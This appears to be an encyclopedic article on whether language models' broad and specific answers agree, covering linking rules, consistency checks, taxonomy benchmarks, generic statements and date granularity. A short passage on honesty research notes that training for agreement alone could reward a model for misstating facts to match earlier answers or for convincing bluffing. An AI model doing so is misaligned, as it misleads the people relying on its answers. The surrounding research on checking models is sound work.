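# Consistency of language model answers across levels of generality

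## What it means for a broad answer and a specific answer to agree

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People ask these models both broad and specific questions, such as about a whole and later about one of its parts, or about a principle and later about a single case. Researchers have compared the answers in studies of dates, probabilities, sets of rules, political principles and models' descriptions of their own behaviour. They ask whether the answers agree and, if not, whether the disagreement comes from the model's judgment, from chance or from how the questions were asked.

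Suppose a host gives a model a dinner menu of lentil soup, grilled fish and baklava and asks whether it is safe for a guest with a nut allergy. The model says it is. In a new conversation, the host asks what goes into baklava, and the model lists pastry, honey and chopped walnuts. The first reply is a broad answer, meaning one about a whole, a category, a principle or an overall verdict. The second is a specific answer, meaning one about a part, a member, a single case or a precise value that falls under the broad answer. Comparing them requires a linking rule, which here is that one dish with nuts makes the whole menu unsafe. A model's answers are consistent when they agree with one another under the linking rule, so these two are inconsistent.

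### Linking rules

Rules for linking broad and specific answers differ in how much a single specific answer can prove. Under entailment, a precise answer implies a coarser one. For example, if a bridge opened on 3 May 1937, it opened in the 1930s. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), a paper on making long answers more reliable by making them vaguer, uses this rule when it instructs a model to rewrite a statement in increasingly general forms, each of which "must remain true if the previous one is true". A model contradicts itself if it gives the 1937 date but denies that the bridge opened in the 1930s. Giving the decade without being able to give the year is consistent, because the decade doesn't imply the year.

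A universal claim has implications in the opposite direction, from the whole to each member. If every room in a hotel has a window, room 14 has one, and a single windowless room refutes the claim. This gets more complicated when there are many members and the answers are plain yes or no. A careful author can stand by each of 300 statements in a book and still admit that the book probably contains a mistake. If the author is 99% sure of each statement and the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. It is then sensible to answer "yes" for every statement and "no" for the whole book, and the apparent conflict disappears once one compares probabilities.

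Sums leave no such slack. If rent is 900, food 400 and transport 150, monthly spending on the three is 1,450 and nothing else. Probabilities obey a weighted version of the same rule,

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z),

where X is the event in question, z runs over the conditions that might hold, exactly one of which does, and P(X | z) is the probability of X if z holds. With a 30% chance of rain, and a match that goes ahead with probability 0.5 in rain and 0.9 in dry weather, the overall probability of a match is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9, which is 0.78.

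Other wholes depend on their worst part. A car fails its inspection if its brakes fail, however good its tyres are, and it passes only if every part passes. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, apply this "any part decides" rule to judge models, which are language models that decide whether a text meets a criterion. On a graded scale, the worst part decides, so a journey with one dangerous leg counts as dangerous. In both cases, if higher numbers mean worse findings, the broad answer is the maximum of the specific answers.

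Generic statements are much looser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* describes them as generalizations that carry no information about how many members of a kind have the property. In a test it credits to Carlson, "all ravens are black" and "most ravens are black" can answer the question "how many ravens are black?", but "ravens are black" cannot. Some generics, such as "dogs are mammals", do seem to require that every member have the property, but many others allow exceptions. "A duck lays eggs" is true although male ducks lay none, so a model that accepts the sentence and denies that a particular male duck lays eggs has made no mistake.

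Principles, like generic statements, allow exceptions. "People should keep their promises" still holds even if keeping a particular promise would lead to someone's death. A model that endorses the principle and approves of a broken promise contradicts itself only if nothing in the case excuses breaking it, and reasonable people may disagree about whether anything does. A mismatch under a generic statement or a principle is therefore a reason to examine the case, whereas a mismatch in a sum is an error.

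### Consistency and accuracy

An answer is accurate if it agrees with the truth or with an accepted reference answer. Two consistent answers can both be inaccurate, and one of two inconsistent answers can still be accurate. Lima, for example, lies about 12 degrees south of the equator. The table shows what a model might answer when asked for the city's hemisphere (the broad question) and its latitude (the specific one).

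| | Broad answer correct | Broad answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers consistent | "Southern Hemisphere"; "12° south" | "Northern Hemisphere"; "12° north" |
| Answers inconsistent | "Southern Hemisphere"; "12° north" | "Northern Hemisphere"; "12° south" |

Two correct answers always fall in the top left cell. But that cell also includes pairs such as "Southern Hemisphere" and "40° south" where the hemisphere is right and the latitude is wrong by about 3,000 kilometres.

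In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out that a model could be consistently wrong, for example by describing a world in which every country lies at the North Pole and covers one square metre. They had models compare pairs of dates, places or relatives. For dates and places, they measured inconsistency by estimating the smallest share of comparisons that would have to be reversed for the whole set to fit a single order. If a model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, reversing one of the three comparisons is enough. If the comparisons have to fit the true order instead, the same measure becomes an ordinary error rate. A model that placed every later historical event before every earlier one would therefore score zero for inconsistency and 100% for error. None of the twelve models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, was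 free of contradictions throughout.

### Checking answers without knowing the truth

True answers always satisfy the linking rule, so a set of answers that breaks it, like the one in the bottom row of the table, must contain an error. A reader can tell this without consulting an atlas. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turned this into a general method for questions that people cannot grade. The tester picks inputs that are related in a known way, works out how the true answers must then be related, and checks whether the model's outputs fit. In the paper's example, if a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it had to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team wins without doing so. A lower figure would have shown that the model had made a mistake, years before the tournament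 began.

A single violation establishes inconsistency and proves that at least one answer is wrong, but it does not show which one. Finding no violations on some inputs does not establish consistency on the rest. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that hold without exception, so that every violation they found was a real error, and accepted that they would find fewer. They note that a tester could catch more by relaxing the rules, but a person would then have to vet each suspected case. Generic statements and principles require this kind of vetting.

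Consistency can also help show that a broad answer is correct. Suppose the linking rule completely determines the broad answer from the specific answers. If every specific answer is correct and the model's broad answer is consistent with them, then the broad answer is also correct, because the true broad answer and the model's both follow from the same specific answers by the same rule. This is useful because a person can often check three bills more easily than a claim about a year's finances.

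Every premise matters, but the one about the specific answers matters most. If a model puts the food bill at 600 when it is really 400, the consistent total is 1,650, which is also 200 too high. Errors can also cancel. Food at 500 and transport at 50 give the correct total of 1,450 even though both figures are wrong. A total for rent, food and transport is also a poor guide to the household's spending if the household pays for insurance too. Entailment never fully meets the first premise, because rejecting one date in 1937 does not settle the decade.

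Training a model to give consistent answers does not necessarily make it truthful. The model can correct the total to fit the food bill, or misstate the food bill to fit a total it has already given, and a reward for agreement alone does not favour the truthful correction. The blog post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* describes a related case. People who do not read French can use a dictionary and a textbook to check what a model tells them about the words and grammar of a French sentence, but they cannot judge its tone. They can still compare the claimed tone with the literal meaning, and ask about the same construction in several contexts. These checks would weed out careless answers and leave a model that is "either telling the truth or bullshitting very convincingly". The post proposes experiments but does not report any results. The hope is that truthfulness may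 be the easier habit for the model to learn when people also enforce it on the questions they can check.

### One call or several

A researcher can collect broad and specific answers in one call, where the model gives them all in a single response, or in separate calls, where the model answers each question without seeing the others. For a probability that depends on K possible conditions, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) needed 1 + 2K separate calls, or seven for three conditions: one for the event, one for each condition, and one for the event under each condition.

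The same-call design shows whether a model can apply the linking rule to answers already in its context. If the host had asked for the ingredients of each dish and then a verdict, the walnuts would already have been in the text when the model gave its verdict. Order matters because what a model has already written influences what it writes next. A model that gives the specific answers first can base its verdict on them, but if it gives the verdict first, it may adjust the specific answers to fit. Agreement within one response is therefore weak evidence about how the model would answer the specific question alone.

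Separate calls supply that evidence, since the model has no earlier answer to match. Liao and colleagues found that the two designs can give opposite results for the same model. Judge models' verdicts on a set of rules agreed almost perfectly with their verdicts on single rules in the same call, but often contradicted their verdicts on single rules in separate calls. But a contradiction across calls is harder to interpret. A question can mean something different when asked alone. For example, a portion that looks small by itself may be about right as one of five courses. The tester has to decide whether the model reasoned badly, read the question differently or happened to answer differently that time.

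A contradiction is easier to define within a single response. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave in their responses, counts a hard contradiction only if two passages concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, use the same conditions, time and measurement convention, and cannot both be true. The response must also not withdraw either claim or present it as an alternative. For example, a response contradicts itself if it first identifies an artefact as a bronze *zun* and then gives "bronze *ding*" as its final answer. "Sales rose over the year" and "sales fell in March" do not contradict each other, because the periods differ. Most of these conditions also apply to answers from separate calls. The exception is withdrawal, because a model cannot withdraw a claim that is not in its context.

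### Noise and rewording

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. This variation compounds when a comparison between levels involves several answers. If a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time on each of ten independent yes-or-no questions, the probability that it gives its usual answer to all ten is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35%.

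Suppose a menu has ten dishes, none of which contains nuts, and a model's usual answers are right for every dish and for the menu as a whole. Even if the model always calls the menu safe, in about 65% of runs it will report nuts in at least one dish, which implies an unsafe menu under the "any part decides" rule. An investigator who treated the answers in each run as the model's usual answers would find contradictions in those runs, although the model's usual answers are consistent. Higher reliability helps less than it seems to when there are many parts. With fifty questions and 99% reliability, at least one stray answer still appears in 39% of runs.

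Noise in this example also pushes the answers in one direction. When the usual answer for every dish is "no nuts", a stray answer can only add nuts, so the dish-by-dish answers look stricter than the answer about the whole menu. Contradictions can therefore lean one way even if the model's underlying judgment is not biased.

Repeating the questions gives a baseline. If the investigator asks each of the ten questions five times and takes the majority answer, the majority matches the usual answer about 99.1% of the time, and all ten match in about 92% of runs, so the apparent contradictions fall from 65% to 8%. In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) warn that a high temperature, which makes a model pick unlikely words more often, may artificially inflate inconsistency.

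Repeating one wording cannot remove the influence of that wording. *Compared to What?* (2026), which measures how targeted changes to a prompt alter a model's answers, therefore requires an effect to exceed both the variation that appears when the prompt stays fixed and the variation that a harmless paraphrase produces. In its tests on medical prompts, some effects exceeded the fixed-prompt variation but were indistinguishable from paraphrase effects. The same caution applies to broad and specific questions, which necessarily differ in wording. Rewording noise is the variation that comes from phrasing or random sampling. Persistent inconsistency is the disagreement between levels that remains after averaging out this noise. Potash estimates it by asking questions in three wordings and subtracting the noise left in the average.

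Researchers often use "consistency" to mean that a model's answers stay the same when a question is reworded, but Novikova and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition in the literature. They distinguish semantic consistency, where questions that mean the same should receive the same answer, from logical consistency, where answers should not contradict one another. One of Fluri and colleagues' chess tests checks whether an engine gives equivalent positions the same evaluation. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or mirroring the board produces an equivalent position. The evaluations of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human, still differed by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1 in 20.2% of 200,000 such positions.

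Broad and specific questions have different correct answers, so testing whether the answers agree requires a rule that links them, rather than a check that they are the same. For example, a model might answer that Lima is in the Northern Hemisphere however the broad question is phrased, and that it is at 12° south however the specific question is phrased. The model would pass a paraphrase test, even though its broad and specific answers would contradict each other every time.

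## Kinds and their members: taxonomies and general statements

In biology, each species belongs to one genus, each genus to one family and each family to one order, so a specific answer determines every broader one. Identifying a bird as a black-footed albatross also places it in the genus *Phoebastria*, the family Diomedeidae and the order Procellariiformes. This rule is as strict as the one linking a date to its decade, but a model has to learn it from examples because the order can't be worked out from the word "albatross".

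### Scoring every level at once

To test a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, researchers show it a photograph and ask a separate multiple-choice question about each level. The usual score is hierarchical consistent accuracy (HCA), the share of images for which every answer is correct:

HCA = (1/N) × Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ,

where N is the number of images and cᵢⱼ is 1 if the answer for image i at level j is correct and 0 otherwise. A single wrong answer reduces the product for that image to zero. Suppose a model sees three photographs of black-footed albatrosses and gives these answers:

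| Level | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Procellariiformes | Procellariiformes | **Pelecaniformes** |
| Family | Diomedeidae | Diomedeidae | Diomedeidae |
| Genus | *Phoebastria* | *Phoebastria* | *Phoebastria* |
| Species | Black-footed albatross | **Laysan albatross** | Black-footed albatross |

Only photograph 1 scores, so HCA is 1/3. For photograph 2, the model named the wrong bird, but its answers are consistent because the Laysan albatross belongs to *Phoebastria*. The answers for photograph 3 conflict, since Pelecaniformes is the order of pelicans and herons. HCA gives both photographs zero because it measures accuracy and consistency together.

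A pure consistency score would count only photograph 3 as a failure. *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (2024) uses such a score, the tree-based inconsistency error rate, which is the share of images where the model's path of answers does not exist in the tree. A model could score perfectly on it by calling every bird a Laysan albatross and giving the correct higher groups for that species each time.

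Researchers often report HCA alongside leaf accuracy, the share of images with a correct answer at the most specific level. In the example, leaf accuracy is 2/3. When the species is right, any wrong answer at a higher level must conflict with it, so the share of images with inconsistent answers is at least leaf accuracy minus HCA. In the example, this difference is 1/3 and comes from photograph 3.

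HCA also falls as a taxonomy gets deeper. A model that is right 90% of the time at each level, with independent errors, has an HCA of 66% over four levels and 53% over six. A low score on a deep taxonomy can therefore reflect a few scattered errors per image.

### Naming a species and misplacing it

In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) built about a million four-choice questions from four image collections and six taxonomies. The smallest taxonomy covers 84 foods on four levels, and the largest covers 5,388 animal species on six. The wrong options at each level were the three incorrect labels that an image-matching model scored as closest to the photograph.

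Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest open model tested, chose the right species for 55% of plant photographs but answered correctly at every level for only 33%, so at least 22% of the photographs received inconsistent answers. The figures for GPT-4o, a proprietary model from 2024, were 63% and 36%. BioCLIP2, an image-matching model that specialises in biology, was much better than either at naming species (95%) but only slightly better at answering correctly at every level (38%).

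The gap was wider for everyday artefacts, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 86% at the leaf level and 21% overall. Those questions are less reliable, however, because many of their answer options overlap. For example, a question about a desktop computer may offer "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment" but count only "machine" as correct. Li, Zheng and Ling (2026) excluded the artefact questions from their tests in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* for this reason.

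The four-choice format can also force a model that gets the species wrong to answer inconsistently. In Tan and colleagues' sample questions about albatrosses, the species options include the pomarine jaeger, a bird of the order Charadriiformes, but the order options do not include Charadriiformes. A model that chose the jaeger would have no consistent order to pick. This problem does not affect the gap between leaf accuracy and HCA, because the correct label is among the options at every level.

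Tan and colleagues investigated why a model can name a plant but misplace it in a taxonomy. They tried new prompts, requests for step-by-step reasoning and, for birds, including the complete taxonomy in the question, but none of these helped much. They then trained separate linear classifiers for each taxonomic level on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal representations of the image. The classifiers were more accurate than the model's own answers, whether they used representations from just after the image encoder or from the last layer of the language model. The visual information was still present in the last layer, so the researchers next examined the language model.

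To test the language model alone, Tan and colleagues replaced each photograph with the name of the species and asked, for example, which order the black-footed albatross belongs to. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached an HCA of only 63.86% on the bird taxonomy, even though the taxonomy has four levels and the question already included the fourth, the species. To check whether the score was low because bird orders are too specialised, they removed levels from the plant taxonomy one at a time. Scores rose as the taxonomy became shallower, but the language models they tested stayed below 90% at every depth.

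They conclude that the language model is the bottleneck in open vision-language models. This also changes what the inconsistency means, because a model that has learned the wrong order for albatrosses can name the bird and choose Pelecaniformes without contradicting what it has learned, even though its answers conflict with the real taxonomy. Missing taxonomic knowledge could explain most of the inconsistency with birds. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B named a photographed bird correctly, it placed the bird correctly at every level about 67% of the time, close to its 64% from names alone. For plants, the figures were about 42% from photographs and 64% from names, so something else must also go wrong when the model works from an image.

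Linear classifiers trained on the language model's representations of species names recovered the plant taxonomy almost perfectly, which Tan and colleagues take to mean that the model stores the taxonomy but fails to express it. But the classifiers learn from the correct labels, so they may supply part of the taxonomy themselves. The researchers also fine-tuned the 7B model on plant photographs, which raised its HCA on plants by 12 points when it was tested with photographs and by 21 points when it was tested with names alone. They see the larger gain on text as support for the bottleneck. It could equally suggest that better knowledge of the taxonomy only partly carries over to images. Also, on birds, the gain was slightly larger with photographs than with names.

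GPT-4o does not fit the explanation. Given only names, it placed 98.81% of the birds and 96.85% of the animals correctly at every level, though only 42.31% of the artefacts. When it named an animal's species correctly from a photograph, it also placed the animal correctly at every higher level only about 67% of the time. So it usually had the linking rule for animals and still broke it. Lucky guesses explain some of these cases. If GPT-4o either recognised an animal or guessed evenly among the four options, about a fifth of its correct species answers were guesses. Even if every such guess came with a mistake at a higher level, roughly one in seven correctly named animals would still be inconsistent. The photograph and name tests used different versions of GPT-4o, so the comparison is slightly uneven. Tan and colleagues suspect another cause for GPT-4o and warn against extending their conclusion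 to proprietary models.

### Naming first, then placing

If a model has learned a species' lineage but doesn't use it when classifying a photograph, adding the species name to the prompt should help. Li and colleagues tested this with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that they had trained to list the full lineage of a photographed plant. When the model identified the species correctly, it got the whole lineage right 79.14% of the time. Supplying the correct species in the prompt raised this figure to 99.52%.

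VL-Taxon builds on this result. In the first stage, the model reasons from the broadest level down and names the species without seeing any answer options. In the second, it is given that name, reasons down through the levels again, and answers the multiple-choice question. Questions about different levels are still asked separately, but each answer can now draw on an explicit species name.

VL-Taxon's training had to avoid a problem from an earlier attempt, in which Li and colleagues used only plant photographs to teach the model to list every level before answering. HCA on plants rose from 18% to 57.5%, but on animals it fell from 20% to 4%, because the model had learned to begin every list with the plant kingdom. For VL-Taxon, they divided 3,771 plant species into two halves and trained the model on worked answers for one half. On the other half they used Group Relative Policy Optimization,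 a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the group's average. They rewarded answers for being correct and for following the required format. They did not reward agreement between levels by itself, so matching a wrong answer at one level with a wrong answer at another brought no extra reward.

The table compares the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B with VL-Taxon, which is the same size. The last column shows how often each model placed an item correctly at every level when it got the species right.

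| Photographs | Leaf accuracy | HCA | All levels correct, given a correct leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 41.6% → 74.4% | 17.7% → 63.0% | 43.6% → 84.8% |
| Animals | 41.3% → 60.7% | 19.4% → 43.7% | 47.6% → 72.0% |
| Birds | 65.5% → 70.9% | 43.8% → 60.7% | 66.2% → 85.5% |

The last column matters most, because a model could raise its HCA just by naming more species correctly. VL-Taxon improved both HCA and the last column on animals and birds, without training on either. Ordinary fine-tuning on plants barely changed the last column for animals (51.3%) or birds (67.2%). Model size also matters, since the untrained 72B model still led on birds, with an HCA of 66.4%.

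Removing the first stage cut HCA on plants from 63.0% to 49.6% but leaf accuracy only from 74.4% to 70.3%. Writing the name first therefore helps mainly with the levels above the species. It presumably has a drawback too, since a model that writes the wrong name may then write a lineage to fit it. *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead trains directly for agreement along the taxonomic path. It reports fewer inconsistent answers, but the method assumes a complete and balanced taxonomy.

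### What robins inherit

A taxonomy classifies penguins as birds but doesn't specify whether they can do what birds typically do. Psychologists call inferring that a kind's members share its properties "property inheritance". For example, someone who learns that birds have a certain hormone will expect robins to have it.

Early language models were unreliable at applying what is true of a kind to its members. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 models on sentences about invented animals, such as a "wug" that is a robin and can therefore fly. The models often seemed to give the invented animal the right properties, but many did much worse, some worse than chance, when the text also mentioned a second invented animal that was a penguin.

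*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) instead used a made-up property, so that models could not rely on memorized facts. The researchers asked four small open models whether, if birds are "daxable", robins are daxable too. Half of the 4,032 pairs matched a category with a member, and half with a non-member. The models gave the expected answer for 79% to 90% of pairs, depending on the model and the similarity measure used to choose non-members. They were also more likely to extend the property to things that resembled the category.

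People show a similar tendency. In experiments from 1998 that Rodriguez and colleagues cite, participants agreed that penguins are birds but were more willing to extend a new property of birds to robins than to penguins. This is a mistake if "birds are daxable" means that every bird is, but it is reasonable if the sentence is a generic statement, since penguins are unusual birds. Resemblance can also mislead under either reading. On one of the study's measures, a bee is more similar to birds than a penguin is, yet a fact about birds implies nothing about bees.

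### Why penguins do not refute "birds fly"

Logicians use the term "default reasoning" for applying a generic statement to members of a kind unless something suggests an exception. For example, "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" support the conclusion that Tweety flies. A careful reasoner who learns that Tweety is a penguin withdraws that conclusion but still accepts that birds fly, because the more specific rule that penguins don't fly takes priority. A model that accepts "birds fly" and denies that penguins fly is therefore reasoning correctly.

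Sometimes two rules conflict and neither is narrower. If Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, the rules don't settle whether someone who is both is a pacifist. A tester also can't replace these rules with counts of members. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) points out that "Canadians are right-handed" is false as a generic statement even though most Canadians are right-handed.

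They tested 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 20 patterns of default reasoning and marked the yes-or-no answers against experts' judgments. On the 15 patterns that experts do not dispute, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 96%. Seven models performed near chance and three far below it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by 11 points on average among models that had scored above 75% without it, although both versions of GPT-4o improved. In some of the written reasoning, models treated a single exception as a counterexample, as if the general statement contained the word "all".

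Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested for this confusion directly by asking models whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". It does not, because Chuck might be an exception, but it does follow if the premise is "all cats are cute". On average, the models answered "yes" about 75% of the time with or without "all".

This could mean that the models treated generic statements as universal ones, or that they missed what "deductively" requires. A general habit of answering "yes" is less likely, because the models correctly declined to draw the usual conclusion in 87% of cases when the premises stated that the individual was an exception. That test is easy, though, since the premises deny the conclusion outright. Results also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers rephrased one of the patterns, the correlation between results on the old and new wordings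 ranged from 0.99 for small changes to −0.05 for one larger change. Results from a single phrasing are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles generic statements.

An exception to a general statement may or may not be a normal member of its kind. An aeroplane without passengers may be normal, but one without wings is broken or unfinished. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024) asked people to rate 208 generic statements from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and 2.6 when the statement began "because they are airplanes". The same change lowered the average for the statement about passengers from 1.8 to 0.6.

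Hu and colleagues estimated truth in six small models from how similar the internal representations of a thing and its property were. The difference between the two kinds of statement largely disappeared once they accounted for how common each property is. They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the rating questions directly, and found a faint difference in GPT-3.5's answers and a clear one in GPT-4's. The change of method may explain part of the contrast with the small models, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked the same questions. The result shows that a model can learn the distinction from text, but not how reliably current models apply it, because the newest model in the study, GPT-4, dates from 2023.

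### How far a general claim reaches

The problem is a practical one in science, where a general claim such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" does not specify how many people it covers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people to rate how widely 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine applied, from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people). Some conclusions were worded as generic statements, some were in the past tense and some included a hedge such as "might". The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

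Psychologists rated the generic versions 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.53 points higher. The past tense, which ties a finding to the people in the study, lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than it lowered laypeople's. Its effect on the two models' ratings was 0.20 and 0.28 points more positive than its effect on laypeople's.

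These ratings show a risk of miscommunication, but they cannot show that the models were wrong, because no fact settles exactly how broad a generic statement is. When Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant finding about a treatment, 6% of the people chose the bare generic wording, while ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.1, like most of the people, usually chose "this study suggests". A researcher may write a generic sentence with one group of patients in mind, and a model may treat it as a claim about nearly everyone. If the model applied that reading to a patient unlike anyone in the trial, its specific answer would be consistent with its broad one, but the researcher could reject both.

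## The same fact stated coarsely and precisely

An exact date determines the month, year, decade and century, whereas people can disagree about how many patients a claim about statins covers. If a model answers that Barack Obama was born on 4 August 1961, its answer implies that he was born in August 1961, in 1961, in the 1960s and in the twentieth century.

To test for agreement, an investigator can ask "When was Barack Obama born?" and "In what year was Barack Obama born?" in separate calls, then compare the years in the two answers. "4 August 1961" agrees with "1961", and so does the wrong date "9 August 1961", but "4 August 1962" does not. A program can derive coarser dates from a full date without looking anything up. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use one that turns "14 March 1879" into March 1879, 1879, the 1870s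 and the nineteenth century. Places are harder because the name "Honolulu" doesn't show which country the city is in. Ellinger and Groh look places up in Wikidata, a public database, and so assume that a model that names a city also knows its country.

*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to date historical events to the year, the month or the day. Accuracy was 27% (GPT-4) to 75% (Llama 3.1 8B) lower for days than for years. The study measured accuracy at each level but not whether a model's answers at different levels agreed. A model that has learned the year and guesses the day will get many days wrong without contradicting itself.

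A fact that is true throughout a period is true on every day within it, so if Obama was president throughout 2011, he was president on 15 November 2011. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 2,003 facts that last for years. They checked, for example, whether a model gave the answer "Barack Obama" a higher probability when the question was about 2011 than when it was about 1998, and ran similar comparisons with months and exact dates. The most reliable model, Gemma 2 27B, favoured the correct period in every comparison for about 10% of facts when the questions named years, and for 6% when months and dates were included. Ammar Khodja and colleagues see this as an early sign that knowledge at one level of precision does not carry over to another. But some of the drop is expected, because each fact then has to pass about three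 times as many comparisons and fails if the model gets any of them wrong.

### Giving credit for coarse answers

If an answer key contains only "4 August 1961", a strict marker will mark "1961" wrong. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced GRANOLA QA (short for "granularity of labels"), an evaluation that accepts correct answers at several levels of detail. They took an existing set of questions about people, places and works, and collected Wikidata's short descriptions of the things named in each question and answer. They then had PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023, use this material to list correct answers from the finest to the coarsest. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?", the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England.

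The resulting dataset, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. When Yona and colleagues checked 124 of the questions by hand, all the generated answers were correct. Some were useless, such as "a music label" for a question about which label represents a singer, and some were in the wrong order.

An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list. It also receives an informativeness score of

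exp(−λ(i − 1)),

where i is the position of the finest answer it matches and λ controls how quickly credit falls. Suppose the list for Obama is "4 August 1961", "August 1961" and "1961", and λ is 0.5. The full date earns 1, the month 0.61 and the year 0.37, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. These scores depend on how many levels the list happens to include. Without "August 1961", the year would earn 0.61 for the same information.

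### Returning what sampled answers share

When Yona and colleagues repeatedly asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born, its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so all three had the right year but the wrong day and month. The researchers' method, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), samples several answers to a question, then asks a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them, or for "IDK" if they share nothing meaningful.

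The table applies DRAG to three invented sets of five answers about Obama. The sets differ only in the fifth answer. The first four are 4 August 1961 (twice), 8 August 1961 and 14 August 1961. For comparison, the last two columns show the most precise answer that at least four of the five support, and then the most frequent full date.

| Fifth answer | DRAG | Supported by four of five | Most frequent date |
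|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 1961 | 1961 | August 1961 | 4 August 1961 |
| 4 August 1962 | The 1960s | August 1961 | 4 August 1961 |
| 4 August 1959 | The twentieth century | August 1961 | 4 August 1961 |

If the aggregating model follows its instructions exactly, one stray answer can make DRAG's answer much less detailed. The risk grows with the number of samples. If 95% of a model's answers fall in 1961, there is only a 36% chance that 20 independent samples all fall in that year, but a 99.7% chance that at least 16 do.

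Yona and colleagues tested DRAG on two sizes of PaLM 2, a model from 2023. When they accepted answers at any level instead of only the finest, DRAG's accuracy rose by nearly 20 points, compared with about 5 points for ordinary answers. These gains measure how many correct but coarse answers a strict answer key would miss. Error rates allow a more direct comparison. DRAG reduced the medium-sized model's wrong answers from 50% to roughly 36%. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" reduced errors by a similar amount, but the model then declined to answer about 20% of questions, compared with 7% under DRAG.

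DRAG has had mixed results with newer models. Ellinger and Groh found that on questions about birth and death dates, it raised accuracy from 61% to 71% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 50% to 63% for Gemma 4 31B. But it lowered accuracy from 38% to 23% for Ministral 3 3B and from 14% to 9% for LFM2.5-1.2B. Some of LFM's outputs repeated parts of the prompt, so a small model may not be able to work out what 20 answers have in common.

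A correct coarse answer may also be a guess. DRAG's accuracy held up for obscure people and places even though exact answers became much less accurate. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had coarser knowledge of those people and places, but they point out that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name.

DRAG builds its coarse answer from precise ones, so it does not show what a model would answer if asked for the coarse fact directly. Yona and colleagues propose questions such as "In what year was Mark Bils born?" for future work.

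### A wrong name or a safe description

DRAG is useful because models tend to give more detail than they can support. This tendency was weak in early models. In *Can Language Models Be Specific?*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2022) gave sentences like "Toronto is located in ..." to models such as BERT and GPT-2, and compared the probabilities of two correct endings, "Ontario" and "Canada". The more specific ending was more probable only about 60% of the time.

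In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) studied a harder choice, between a specific ending that is wrong and a general one that is right. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as a conversation needs but say only what they have evidence for. A speaker who is unsure which town someone comes from can retreat to naming the country.

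The researchers used Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because its training text is public. They tested sentences about real people, companies and products, such as the cyclist Allan Peiper, who was born in Victoria, and versions of them with invented names that rarely or never occurred in that text. For each sentence, they compared the probabilities each model gave to a specific ending, such as "Victoria", and to general endings, such as "his hometown" or "a region in his country". The smaller models gave higher probability to the general endings and the larger ones to the specific endings, even for invented names. Longer descriptions of the person strengthened the preference for specific endings.

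Srinivas and colleagues suggest that small models store few rare names and so favour common words, while large models reproduce the detailed style of encyclopaedias and news. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations could usually tell real names from invented ones. Such classifiers could also often predict whether the next words would be specific, though this was tested in only two models. The models therefore had information that could have helped them give a safer answer.

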